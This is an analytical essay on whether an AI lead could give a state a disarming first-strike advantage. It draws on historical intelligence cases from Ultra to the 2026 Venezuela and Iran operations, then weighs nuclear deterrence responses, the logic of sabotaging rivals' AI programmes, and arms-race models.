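The British called the intelligence from their most important decrypted messages Ultra. From June 1941 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read the German navy's Enigma messages almost as soon as they were sent, and the Admiralty steered convoys away from waiting U-boats. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, reports in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992) that sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month in the four months to June to an average of 120,000 in the second half of the year.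 He cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships. Spread over six months, that implies the U-boats would otherwise have sunk about three times as much as they did.

The Atlantic also shows that intelligence could not defeat the U-boats without enough ships and aircraft. Bletchley could not read the U-boats' messages from February 1942, when the U-boats adopted a better Enigma machine, until December. Sinkings then dropped, but in March 1943 they rose again, nearly to a level that would have cut Britain's supply line. The British could still read the messages, but there were now so many U-boats that convoys could not go around them. The Allies won that spring by attacking the U-boats with stronger escorts, better radar, and aircraft that could finally cover the middle of the ocean. Hinsley calls Ultra's influence on this offensive enormous but lists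 it as one factor among several.

The strategist Edward Luttwak writes in the Los Angeles Times' *A fight between spies and might* (2004) that one destroyer in the Atlantic with good intelligence could achieve more than a hundred without it. But Bell (2001), in *Decoding History*, thinks historians often inflated the role of Ultra, the Allied codebreaking intelligence, once they learned of it in 1974.

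### How much did Ultra shorten the war?

Hinsley (1993), in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe "by not less than two years and probably by four", though he believed the Allies would have won without it. Without Ultra, he reasoned, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. U-boats would also have slowed the build-up for the invasion of France, delaying the invasion from 1944 to 1946 or later. By then Germany would have finished its coastal defences and brought new submarines and jet aircraft into service.

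The atomic bomb is the weak point in this argument. When an audience member raised it, Hinsley said it lay outside proper counterfactual history, but that there would have been quite a high chance of the Allies dropping it on Germany. The United States had a usable bomb about three months after Germany surrendered. If atomic bombing had ended the war in Europe by early 1946, Ultra would have shortened it by less than a year.

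Hinsley's estimate of how much Ultra shortened the war also varied. A British Academy memoir records his view that the war might have lasted two years longer without Ultra, and "certainly one year". According to a letter in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, he gave his 1993 talk without knowing that a journal would publish it.

John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told the BBC that Bletchley Park's codebreaking hastened victory in the Second World War, though not necessarily by as much as some estimates claim (*Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*). He thinks codebreaking mattered more in the much smaller Falklands War of 1982, when Britain could read Argentine orders within hours. He doubts that Britain could have retaken the islands without that intelligence.

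### Crete: knowing the plan and losing

In May 1941 Ultra gave the British full details of the German plan to invade Crete by air. Richter notes in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* that the defenders also had far more troops and heavy weapons. Where they were well placed, they shot down many of the paratroopers. But the Germans captured the airfield at Maleme, flew in reinforcements and took the island in less than two weeks. German losses were so heavy that Hinsley calls the victory Pyrrhic.

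Historians still dispute why the defence of Crete failed. Antony Beevor and Callum MacDonald blame the commander, General Bernard Freyberg, who they think misread a decrypt, expected a landing from the sea, and delayed the counter-attack on Maleme. NZHistory's *The Controversies* finds this too simple but accepts that Freyberg left important ground unguarded. Freyberg's son wrote in The Spectator's *The truth about Crete* (1991) that his father had understood the warning but that his father's superior, General Archibald Wavell, did not allow him to act on it. Bennett, an intelligence officer who wrote some of the signals sent to Freyberg, thinks the dispute is even more about how the intelligence was used than about what it contained. Keegan credits the German soldiers' courage.

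An AI adviser might have read the signal correctly and urged an immediate counter-attack, but it could not have moved the battalions faster or overruled Wavell.

### Surprise and secrecy

Luttwak's best argument against Keegan is that war is hard mainly because the enemy reacts, and that a surprised enemy is only a set of targets until it recovers. A state launching a disarming strike would want its enemy to be unable to react in this way.

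Of the battles in this section, the Israeli air attack that opened the Six-Day War on 5 June 1967, one of Elder's five cases, most closely resembles such a strike. Israeli intelligence knew the Egyptian air force's routine, and the attack came after the dawn patrols had landed. In a few hours Israel destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them on the ground, and it controlled the air for the rest of the war. Even though the aircraft were in the open at known bases, dozens survived. They hardly affected the war, but a few dozen surviving nuclear weapons would have changed its outcome.

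A state that repeatedly uses secret knowledge risks losing it. To protect Ultra, the British had to choose which ships to sink and when. Before they attacked a supply ship that Ultra had located in the Mediterranean, they sent an aircraft or submarine to be seen near it, so that the enemy would think a patrol had found the ship by chance. Hinsley says the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25. In the Atlantic, British pilots spread a cover story about miraculous radar.

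A disarming strike would largely avoid this problem, because the attacker would use all its knowledge at once. A state pressing a rival in small steps would face the problem constantly, since each success could show the rival what that state could see.

The rival might also keep its communications secret by using old technology. Bletchley broke the German machine ciphers, but it could not read messages encoded with the new paper codebooks that the Italian armed forces introduced in 1940. The Italians warned the Germans that the Allies might be reading machine ciphers, but the Germans dismissed the warning.

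### The electronic barrier in Laos

From late 1967 the United States tried to watch the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of jungle roads through Laos that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Aircraft dropped sensors that detected sound and ground vibration. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a surveillance centre, which analysed them, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. Correll's magazine article, also titled *Igloo White*, puts the total at 20,000 sensors. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had expected the whole barrier to cost about $1 billion.

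The US Air Force estimated that it had destroyed tens of thousands of trucks. A 1971 Senate staff report noted that its claims for 1970 greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy in Laos believed were in all of North Vietnam. Crews counted destroyed trucks from the air at night, seldom found wrecks by day, and could not check on the ground. North Vietnam repaired roads, built bypasses, hid its trucks by day and tried to fool the sensors. In spring 1972 it invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery.

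Historians disagree about how much the bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail reduced the supplies that arrived. Even complete knowledge of the trail would not have removed the political limits on bombing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail*, pilots could see supplies massed in North Vietnam but usually had to wait to attack until the supplies had been split into small loads under the jungle, because the White House feared a wider war.

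Modern sensors and software would distinguish a truck from a decoy much better than those of 1967. But the error in the truck counts matters for any attacker, because the Air Force judged its success from the same incomplete data it used to find targets. *The War against Trucks*, an Air Force history of the campaign, warns that what "has succeeded brilliantly in tests may fail in actual combat".

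### The 1991 Gulf War and Biddle's argument

In 1991 an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in Kuwait in six weeks. It had satellites, stealth aircraft and guided bombs, and it quickly crippled Iraq's air defences and parts of its command network. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops. The best published casualty forecast was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Many American planners concluded that the struggle for information would decide future wars.

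Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, rejects that conclusion. The air campaign destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks but less than 24% of those in the Republican Guard, its best troops. About 2,000 tanks survived, four times as many as the German army had in Normandy in July 1944, and some of their crews fought back. At the Battle of 73 Easting, three company-sized American cavalry troops advanced through a sandstorm and destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

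Better tanks cannot fully explain this. US Marines with 1960s tanks lost fewer of them than the Army, which had the newest model. Biddle argues that the coalition's technology and its advantage in skill multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi crews made basic mistakes, such as heaping sand around their tanks, which marked their positions without stopping shells. Against such crews, new American sights and guns performed almost as well as on a test range. Biddle tested different conditions in a computer re-creation of 73 Easting and concluded that without the Iraqi mistakes, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the forecasts.

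Critics disputed Biddle's argument in the same journal in 1997, and the Marines' experience also counts against it, because it suggests that skill alone might have been enough. Either way, there are two lessons for AI. The first is that a large lead could give one state better weapons and better-trained forces at the same time, and Biddle's argument implies that having both would help more than the sum of their separate effects. The second is that an attacker would need the enemy to make mistakes, and crews who have spent decades practising how to hide nuclear missiles may make fewer than Iraqi tank crews did.

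Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years after the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War, and coalition pilots could not find his mobile Scud launchers despite near-total control of the air. But Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that by the end of the 1990s, after an air campaign had also made Serbia give way over Kosovo, the dominant view was that the United States could achieve its goals largely through air power.

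### Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001

In late 2001 a few hundred American special forces and CIA officers, working with Afghan allies and directing air strikes, helped overthrow the Taliban government in about two months. In 2003 the United States reached Baghdad in three weeks. Against an opponent that fought in the open, being able to see and hit targets from a distance was an enormous advantage.

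Information superiority achieved less against hidden opponents. In December 2001 American commanders had good reason to think that Osama bin Laden was in the mountains at Tora Bora. They had fewer than 100 American commandos there and relied on Afghan militias and Pakistani troops to block the exits, and he escaped. In March 2002, before Operation Anaconda, the US military concentrated its surveillance on a valley of roughly 100 square kilometres. Biddle's *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* found that the surveillance had located fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions there before ground troops ran into them. An attacker that found fewer than half of a great power's nuclear launchers would leave dozens of them intact.

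In Iraq, General Stanley McChrystal's special operations task force combined intercepted calls, drone video and captured documents so quickly that one raid supplied the targets for the next. By his account, its raids rose from 18 in August 2004 to about 300 a month two years later. The raids killed many insurgent leaders, including Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006. But 2006 was the deadliest year of the war for Iraqi civilians. Violence fell sharply from 2007, when more American troops arrived and Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda, and scholars still argue about how much each contributed.

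In Afghanistan the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, after nearly 20 years of American surveillance and raids. The United States could find individual commanders but could not make Afghans support the government it preferred. Winning that support is a different aim from disarming an enemy, so the defeat is weak evidence about a first strike. It is more relevant to subnuclear dominance, which would require a rival government to keep giving way.

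### Ukraine: when both sides can see

The United States predicted Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and published much of its intelligence, but Russia invaded anyway. Ukraine then used American intelligence and its own drones to strike Russian headquarters and ammunition depots with guided rockets. Russia moved the depots farther back and learned to jam satellite navigation. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing Ukrainian assessments, that fewer than one in ten American Excalibur guided shells were hitting their targets.

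In the summer of 2023 Ukraine attacked in the south with Western tanks and extensive Western intelligence, but mines and Russian drones stopped the attack after about 17 kilometres. General Valery Zaluzhny, who then commanded Ukraine's armed forces, told *The Economist* that each side could see everything the other was doing. Any large group of vehicles near the front came under fire within minutes. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and again in 2025.

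Visibility was never complete. In August 2024 Ukraine gathered thousands of troops and broke into Russia's Kursk region, apparently to Moscow's surprise. Russia could probably see some of the troops but did not understand their purpose.

The war in Ukraine is a good guide to wars between states with similar surveillance, but not to a war in which only one side can track the other's forces. If one army had lost its drones and satellites in 2023, the other might have advanced quickly.

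### Seizing and killing leaders in 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The CIA had watched him for months, and press accounts describe a source close to him. General Caine said American intelligence had learned how Maduro moved, what he ate and what he wore. More than 150 aircraft took part, and no American died.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude model in the operation, through software made by Palantir. The model's role is not publicly known. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with much of the same government. Washington obtained changes to Venezuela's oil laws and the release of some prisoners, a substantial gain from one night's fighting, but the ruling party remained in office.

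On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. The *New York Times* reported that the CIA had tracked Khamenei for months and learned of a meeting he would attend that morning. According to the *Financial Times*, Israel had hacked most of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used algorithms to work out the routines of Khamenei's guards.

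AI's clearest role was in choosing targets. Scharre and Depp confirm that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. The *Washington Post* reported that the military's Maven system, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A strike that day destroyed a girls' school in Minab, where Iranian officials said more than 160 people died. The *New York Times* later reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed the strike on outdated target data, which the software had not corrected.

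The result dazzled some commentators. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes the killings as "frictionless" and warns that similar tools could encourage strikes on nuclear weapons before launch. It also gives one of the few public figures for the accuracy of such software. A system that Rhombus Power, an American company, sells to governments made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 (78%) were right. That accuracy may be very useful to an analyst who can check each prediction, but it is far below what a disarming strike would need.

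Killing Khamenei did not stop Iran from fighting. Iran's foreign minister told Al Jazeera that military units were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within about ten days, and Iran kept control of the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump had urged Iranians to take over their government, but they had not done so.

The intelligence gap in these two operations was probably as wide as in any war between states since 1991. But neither Venezuela nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and their surviving commanders could not destroy an American city. If Iran's units had held nuclear missiles with the same advance instructions, killing the leader could have triggered their launch.

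### The conquistadors

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. They think superintelligence would speed up all later military invention, so it might give a larger advantage than any side had in the wars above. Britain in 1941 read its enemy's messages but fought with similar ships, whereas Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, had steel, horses and guns that his opponents had never seen.

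Later events support the comparison less well. In November 1519 Cortés took the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlan, and governed through him for some months. In June 1520 the city's people revolted, Moctezuma died, and the Spanish fled with heavy losses. Cortés lost control even though he had held the ruler, had better weapons and got good information from his interpreter, Malintzin.

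Cortés won in 1521 after smallpox had killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population, including Moctezuma's successor. By then he had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Historians disagree about how much weight to give disease, allies and Spanish weapons, but few think 500 men with steel swords could have conquered the empire alone.

A superintelligent system might find allies, sow divisions and exploit weaknesses much better than Cortés did, so his dependence on local help does not settle what such a system could do. The greater difference is that the Aztecs could not strike back at Spain. Russian or Chinese leaders could hit American cities with missiles designed decades earlier, even if a new American weapon confused them, as long as some of the missiles survived and could still get through.

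The Aztecs also had only two years to learn how the Spanish fought. The Mapuche, in what is now Chile, had much longer. They adopted the horse, changed their tactics, and kept most of their land south of the Biobío River independent until the nineteenth century.

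## How a threatened state can restore its ability to retaliate

The Mapuche had generations to learn how the Spanish fought, but a nuclear state might have a few years or less to adapt to a rival that used AI to find its launchers or build a missile shield. Whether its deterrent survived would depend on how fast the rival turned AI into working weapons and how fast the threatened state changed its forces in response.

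### The window of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability is a period in which one side's new capability has outrun the other side's countermeasures. Suppose the leader needs $D$ years to deploy a capability, the rival notices $n$ years after the work begins, and the rival then needs $R$ years to respond. The window opens when the leader finishes and closes when the rival does, so it lasts

$$W = n + R - D$$

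years, and if the result is zero or less there is no window.

| | Rival notices at once | Rival notices after one year | Rival notices only when the capability is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment takes 3 years, response takes 2 | none | none | 2 years |
| Deployment takes 2 years, response takes 3 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

If the leader needs a year longer to build the capability than its rival needs to respond, it gains no advantage over a rival that notices within the first year. If the rival needs a year longer instead, it is exposed for at least a year, even if it notices immediately. If the leader keeps the capability secret until it is ready, the rival is exposed for as long as its response takes, regardless of how quickly the leader built the capability.

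The formula leaves out anything the leader does after the rival responds. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects no technical advantage to last long, because competitors copy it or develop something better. That is a fair description of competitors with similar resources, but a leader whose AI shortened every design cycle might gain a new advantage before losing the old one.

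### What a rival can see being built

Satellites and interceptors are hard to hide. Amateurs with telescopes track satellites, and nobody could miss the rocket launches needed for a constellation like the one Pimpale proposes. The United States announced Golden Dome years before it could buy the first orbital interceptor, so for missile defence $n$ is close to zero.

A state could make a breakthrough in analysing data it already holds without launching anything. The US Navy, for example, has recorded sounds in the ocean for decades. If a new AI model found a faint pattern in those recordings that revealed one class of submarine, nothing outside the data centre would change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of its abilities are often very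 wrong. Germany kept using Enigma throughout the Second World War because it saw no convincing sign that the British were reading it.

An attacker would still need live sensors good enough for the new method to work, because old data alone would not be enough for a strike. The threatened state can also make archived data less useful by choosing new patrol routes at random or changing the machinery that gives a submarine its characteristic sound. It would have to do this routinely, because a hidden breakthrough would give it no warning.

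### What each response costs

The costs and times below are rough judgements, apart from the five years, which comes from China's silo programme.

| Response | Cost | Time needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol routes, more launchers out of garrison | low | days to weeks | the other side thinks an attack is coming |
| Higher alert, launch on warning | low if the warning system exists | days to months | a false alarm starts a war |
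| Delegated or automated launch | very low | days to months | unauthorised or mistaken launch |
| Threat of uncontrollable retaliation | low | weeks | the threat comes true by accident |
| Stored warheads loaded onto existing missiles | low | weeks to months | each launcher becomes a more valuable target |
| New silos, launchers and decoys | billions of dollars | about five years for China's silos | a faster arms race |
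| New delivery systems | billions of dollars | five years to well over ten | a faster arms race, and weapons that are harder to control |

The responses a frightened government could finish within weeks tend to be the ones most likely to cause an accidental war. The safer ones take years, so a state with long warning can restore its deterrent without loosening control of its nuclear forces.

### China's build-up

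China is the best current example of a state enlarging its nuclear forces so that more of them would survive an attack. According to the Pentagon, China's stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 620 warheads, but that figure is not fully independent of the Pentagon's. It reaches that total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos, and Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos.

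The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, though production slowed in 2024. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites an estimate that China added only about 20 in 2025. To reach 1,000 during 2030, China would have to add some 75 to 95 a year. Since 2022 the Pentagon has not repeated its projection of about 1,500 by 2035.

American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but it had perhaps a quarter of that. More recent forecasts have been too low. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes the general who then commanded American nuclear forces as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made".

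Plutonium supply may limit how fast China can add warheads after 2030. In 2023 China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, which Kristensen and colleagues think might be enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. Two new reactors at Xiapu could by some estimates produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for some 80 warheads at about four kilograms each. China insists the reactors are civilian, and some experts call this type of reactor an extremely inefficient way to make weapons material. AI might improve warhead designs, but it would do little to make reactors produce plutonium faster.

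Mahmud (2026) reports in *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion* that Chinese officials deny being in an arms race. China began building its silo fields in March 2020, before superhuman AI was a serious military worry, so they were probably not a response to AI. The expansion still helps against an AI-equipped attacker. If China doubled its 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would have about a 7% chance of destroying them all, down from about 27%.

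China's silo programme also shows how a response can fail without anyone outside noticing. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly, so some of the launchers China had added might not have been able to fire. Around that time, Kristensen's team saw camouflage structures over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs.

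### Higher alert and looser control

China keeps its stored warheads in regional depots and a central depot in the Qinling mountains. Analysts describe six stages of alert, and base commanders are not authorized to launch on a formal order until the fourth. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack would probably follow a period of tension, which would give China time to move warheads to the missiles. But an attacker with a secret advantage would have a reason to strike during a calm period. If Beijing feared that, it could keep warheads on its missiles permanently.

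China seems to be preparing for something like launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before an incoming strike lands. The Pentagon says Chinese forces now practise what they call an "early warning counterstrike", and Korda notes that China's ground radars can probably confirm a satellite alert before the warheads arrive. In a November 2021 exercise, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but its commander ordered an immediate launch. The Chinese report on the exercise did not specify whether the battalion was nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China might only want the ability to launch quickly in a crisis, not a policy of launching on warning.

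Launching on warning increases the risk of accidental war. Suppose, for illustration, that a convincing false alarm occurs once every ten years on average. If leaders who prefer to wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating would launch by mistake in 1% of false alarms, the risk of accidental war over 20 years is about 2%. If a policy of launching on warning raises that 1% to 10%, the 20-year risk is about 18%.

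Leaders can also give launch authority to more people, or to machines, as some expected the Soviet Union to do with Perimeter. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes growing uncertainty about how far governments are building AI into nuclear command. Delegation would be especially awkward for China, where President Xi has purged so many senior officers, including missile force leaders, that Kristensen and colleagues doubt he would hand over warheads in normal times.

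### New weapons and deliberate loss of control

New delivery systems help most when they make an attacker's investment useless. The Pentagon estimates that China has replaced the missiles on its submarines with the longer-range JL-3, so the boats can threaten more of the United States from waters that China can defend. A state that feared for its launchers and submarines might turn to nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs, which missile defences cannot stop. These take longer to develop or deploy than a new alert policy, but their crews could more easily be sure of their orders than a commander with five minutes to decide.

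A state that could no longer guarantee retaliation might instead try to convince its enemy that retaliation would be hard to prevent. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A government could announce that its surviving crews would fire if they lost contact for a day, or that an automated system would launch without human approval. If an attacker thought there was a 10% chance that such a system would work and fire 50 warheads, a first strike that had looked safe would carry the same chance of losing dozens of cities.

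Herman Kahn, another Cold War strategist, imagined the extreme version in 1960, a "doomsday machine" that would kill everyone on Earth if it detected an attack. It would not need to reach the enemy's territory, so an enemy could not defend against it by finding submarines or intercepting missiles. Kahn rejected the idea because nobody could control the machine if something went wrong. The threat also works only if the enemy believes it, and a state would struggle to prove that it had given up control.

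### Sabotage of the leader's AI programme

A threatened state can also slow the leader down, which increases $D$ in the formula. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert tampering with training runs, open cyber attacks, missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

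"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states can already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, because sabotage is easier than protection. A data centre could be built underground, but by the paper's estimate construction would take three to five times as long and total costs would reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends putting data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each step of escalation means, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.

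Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the idea of deterrence by sabotage into three claims, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (Delaney's estimate is about 70%). China must then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that China's decision depends partly on how it expects Washington to react.

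China might hold back for fear of escalation, or because it expects to catch up anyway. It would also have trouble deciding when to act, because an AI project, unlike a nuclear explosion, becomes dangerous gradually, and the leader can add computing power a little at a time. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter, since Russia is cautious even though it does not know exactly which incursion would make NATO shoot down an aircraft. Vague threats may work against giant training runs, but they work much less well against a small team that uses an existing model to search old sonar recordings. A rival might never notice that work, and could not undo it by wrecking a data centre afterwards.

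Critics at RAND object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that a rival may treat such an attempt as an act of war. Whichever view is right, the attacking state and its target could each sincerely believe they were defending themselves, so a limited attack on a data centre could grow into a larger war.

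### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that would justify an American race to superintelligence also give a reason not to race. The race makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But then a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished, gambling that a limited cyber or conventional strike would not lead to full nuclear retaliation. Advocates have given such a rival reason to worry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

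They see only three ways to avoid the danger. The rival could be unaware of what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is no race. The project could stay secret, which its size makes unlikely. Or the rival could believe it had a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Good security against spies does not solve the problem either, because it gives the rival more reason to attack, while weak security lets spies steal the research and erase the lead.

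Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability $q$ expects $10q$ points from holding back and $2q + (1-q)$ from racing, so it should hold back whenever $q$ is above one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone, which is only 2 because they believe even the winner would probably suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were above 10, the state should race whatever it expects the other to do.

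*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from the more pessimistic case and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although cooperation would produce the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the analysis includes risks to both states, such as AI that nobody controls.

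Real governments have been more cautious than these models might suggest. In the early 1960s, the United States had an enormous advantage over China and considered crippling its nuclear programme, but let it test its first bomb in 1964. A threatened state may also have little reason to bomb a data centre if it believes its deterrent would survive. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to cancel a nuclear deterrent even if the attacker had superintelligence.

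### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. The idea comes from the Cold War, which stabilised when each side's forces became so hard to destroy that striking first offered little. In terms of the window, this strategy shortens $R$ without requiring anyone to interfere with $D$.

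The strategy is written for a state in or near the lead, but much of it would also suit one that is behind. Buried cables, spare command posts and hidden launchers work against many kinds of attack, including unforeseen ones. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war. A resilient state can ignore some of its rival's progress, but it needs enough technical skill to recognise a new threat and respond in time.

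### Why a leader might refuse a treaty

Governments could also agree to keep each other's deterrents intact. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted until Washington withdrew in 2002. Inspectors can count interceptors and radar satellites, so a similar treaty could rule out the most expensive ways to carry out a disarming strike. Since New START expired, however, no treaty has capped any of the three largest arsenals. Ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin planned for November in Shenzhen, a senior American official said he expected no deal on nuclear reductions, according to El Cronista. Beijing had shown little interest, and Moscow wanted any agreement to cover Britain and France.

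Limits on AI itself would be harder to check. Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium without verification "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They suggest AI inspectors that could examine a facility and report only whether it had broken the rules. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. But software for analysing radar images is probably more relevant to finding launchers, and it would not look very different from civilian AI.

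The state leading in AI might refuse even a treaty it could verify, because it would give up an advantage that might be permanent and inspections could reveal how it got ahead. It might also expect its rival to break the agreement once the gap had closed. The rival, in turn, has reason to distrust the leader, because international pressure would no longer restrain a state with decisive superiority. Delaney mentions one possible guarantee, but doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. The leader would train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without the same rule. A leader is more likely to sign a treaty if it expects its lead to be short or fears losing control of its own AI.

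### China and Russia

China can adapt quickly because it has its own AI companies, which Pimpale puts only months behind the American ones, and factories that can make launchers and decoys in large numbers. CNN found that sites linked to its missile production had grown by 21 million square feet, about two square kilometres, since 2020. Its main weakness is that it has few warheads ready to fire today. A period of vulnerability that began suddenly in the next few years would therefore be more dangerous for China than one in the mid-2030s, if its build-up continues. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's AI methods will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might respond late.

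Russia's missiles are ready to fire, but it has little AI industry with which to find its own weaknesses or match an attacker's software. It has about 2,600 undeployed warheads in its stockpile and could load some of them onto existing missiles now that no treaty forbids it, but this would not add launchers. Unless China helped, Russia would have to rely on methods that need no advanced AI, such as cable links, dispersal, faster launch and delegated launch authority. Delaney thinks Russia may also have more reason than China to sabotage a foreign AI project, since it cannot compete in any other way.

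### Whether deterrence would cost more accidents

A threatened state can keep its deterrent without accepting a much higher risk of accidental war. More launchers, quieter submarines and stronger communications let leaders wait before they respond. Kristensen and colleagues note that a larger arsenal could make China's leaders less worried about surviving an attack and so less likely to overreact. If the threat is widely foreseen, a rich state such as China would probably adapt this way.

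Under a fast or hidden threat a state's choices are much worse, because launch on warning and delegation may be the only measures it can put in place in time. Russia might depend on them for years. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken belief that a first strike is possible could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis, so the state ahead in AI may face this danger whether or not its AI can do what its rival fears. Small steps, such as giving notice of missile launches, could reduce the danger. China warned the United States and France, but not Japan or the Philippines, before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It has so far shown no interest in a regular arrangement with Washington for announcing such launches.

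## Whether a leader would act on a near-complete advantage

If the technical work goes well and the rival adapts too slowly, the state with the AI lead could destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons and intercept most of the rest. In a war it would expect to lose two cities, or perhaps none, instead of twenty. Its leaders would still have to decide whether they believe that estimate and whether the advantage is worth acting on.

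### Two cities or twenty

On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. The first, which dominates among academics, holds that unless a state is very confident of destroying all of its opponent's nuclear weapons, the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters. Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) is one of the fullest statements of this position. Its reasoning is that almost no gain is worth losing even a few cities, so a leader who expects to lose a few behaves much like one who expects to lose everything.

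The second school favours damage limitation, which Winter-Levy says has long been American policy. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that a leader who expects to lose less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one, so his threats are more credible. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long conclude from Soviet-era documents and interviews that Soviet leaders in the 1970s and 1980s did not take their second-strike capability for granted and worried about American efforts to undermine it.

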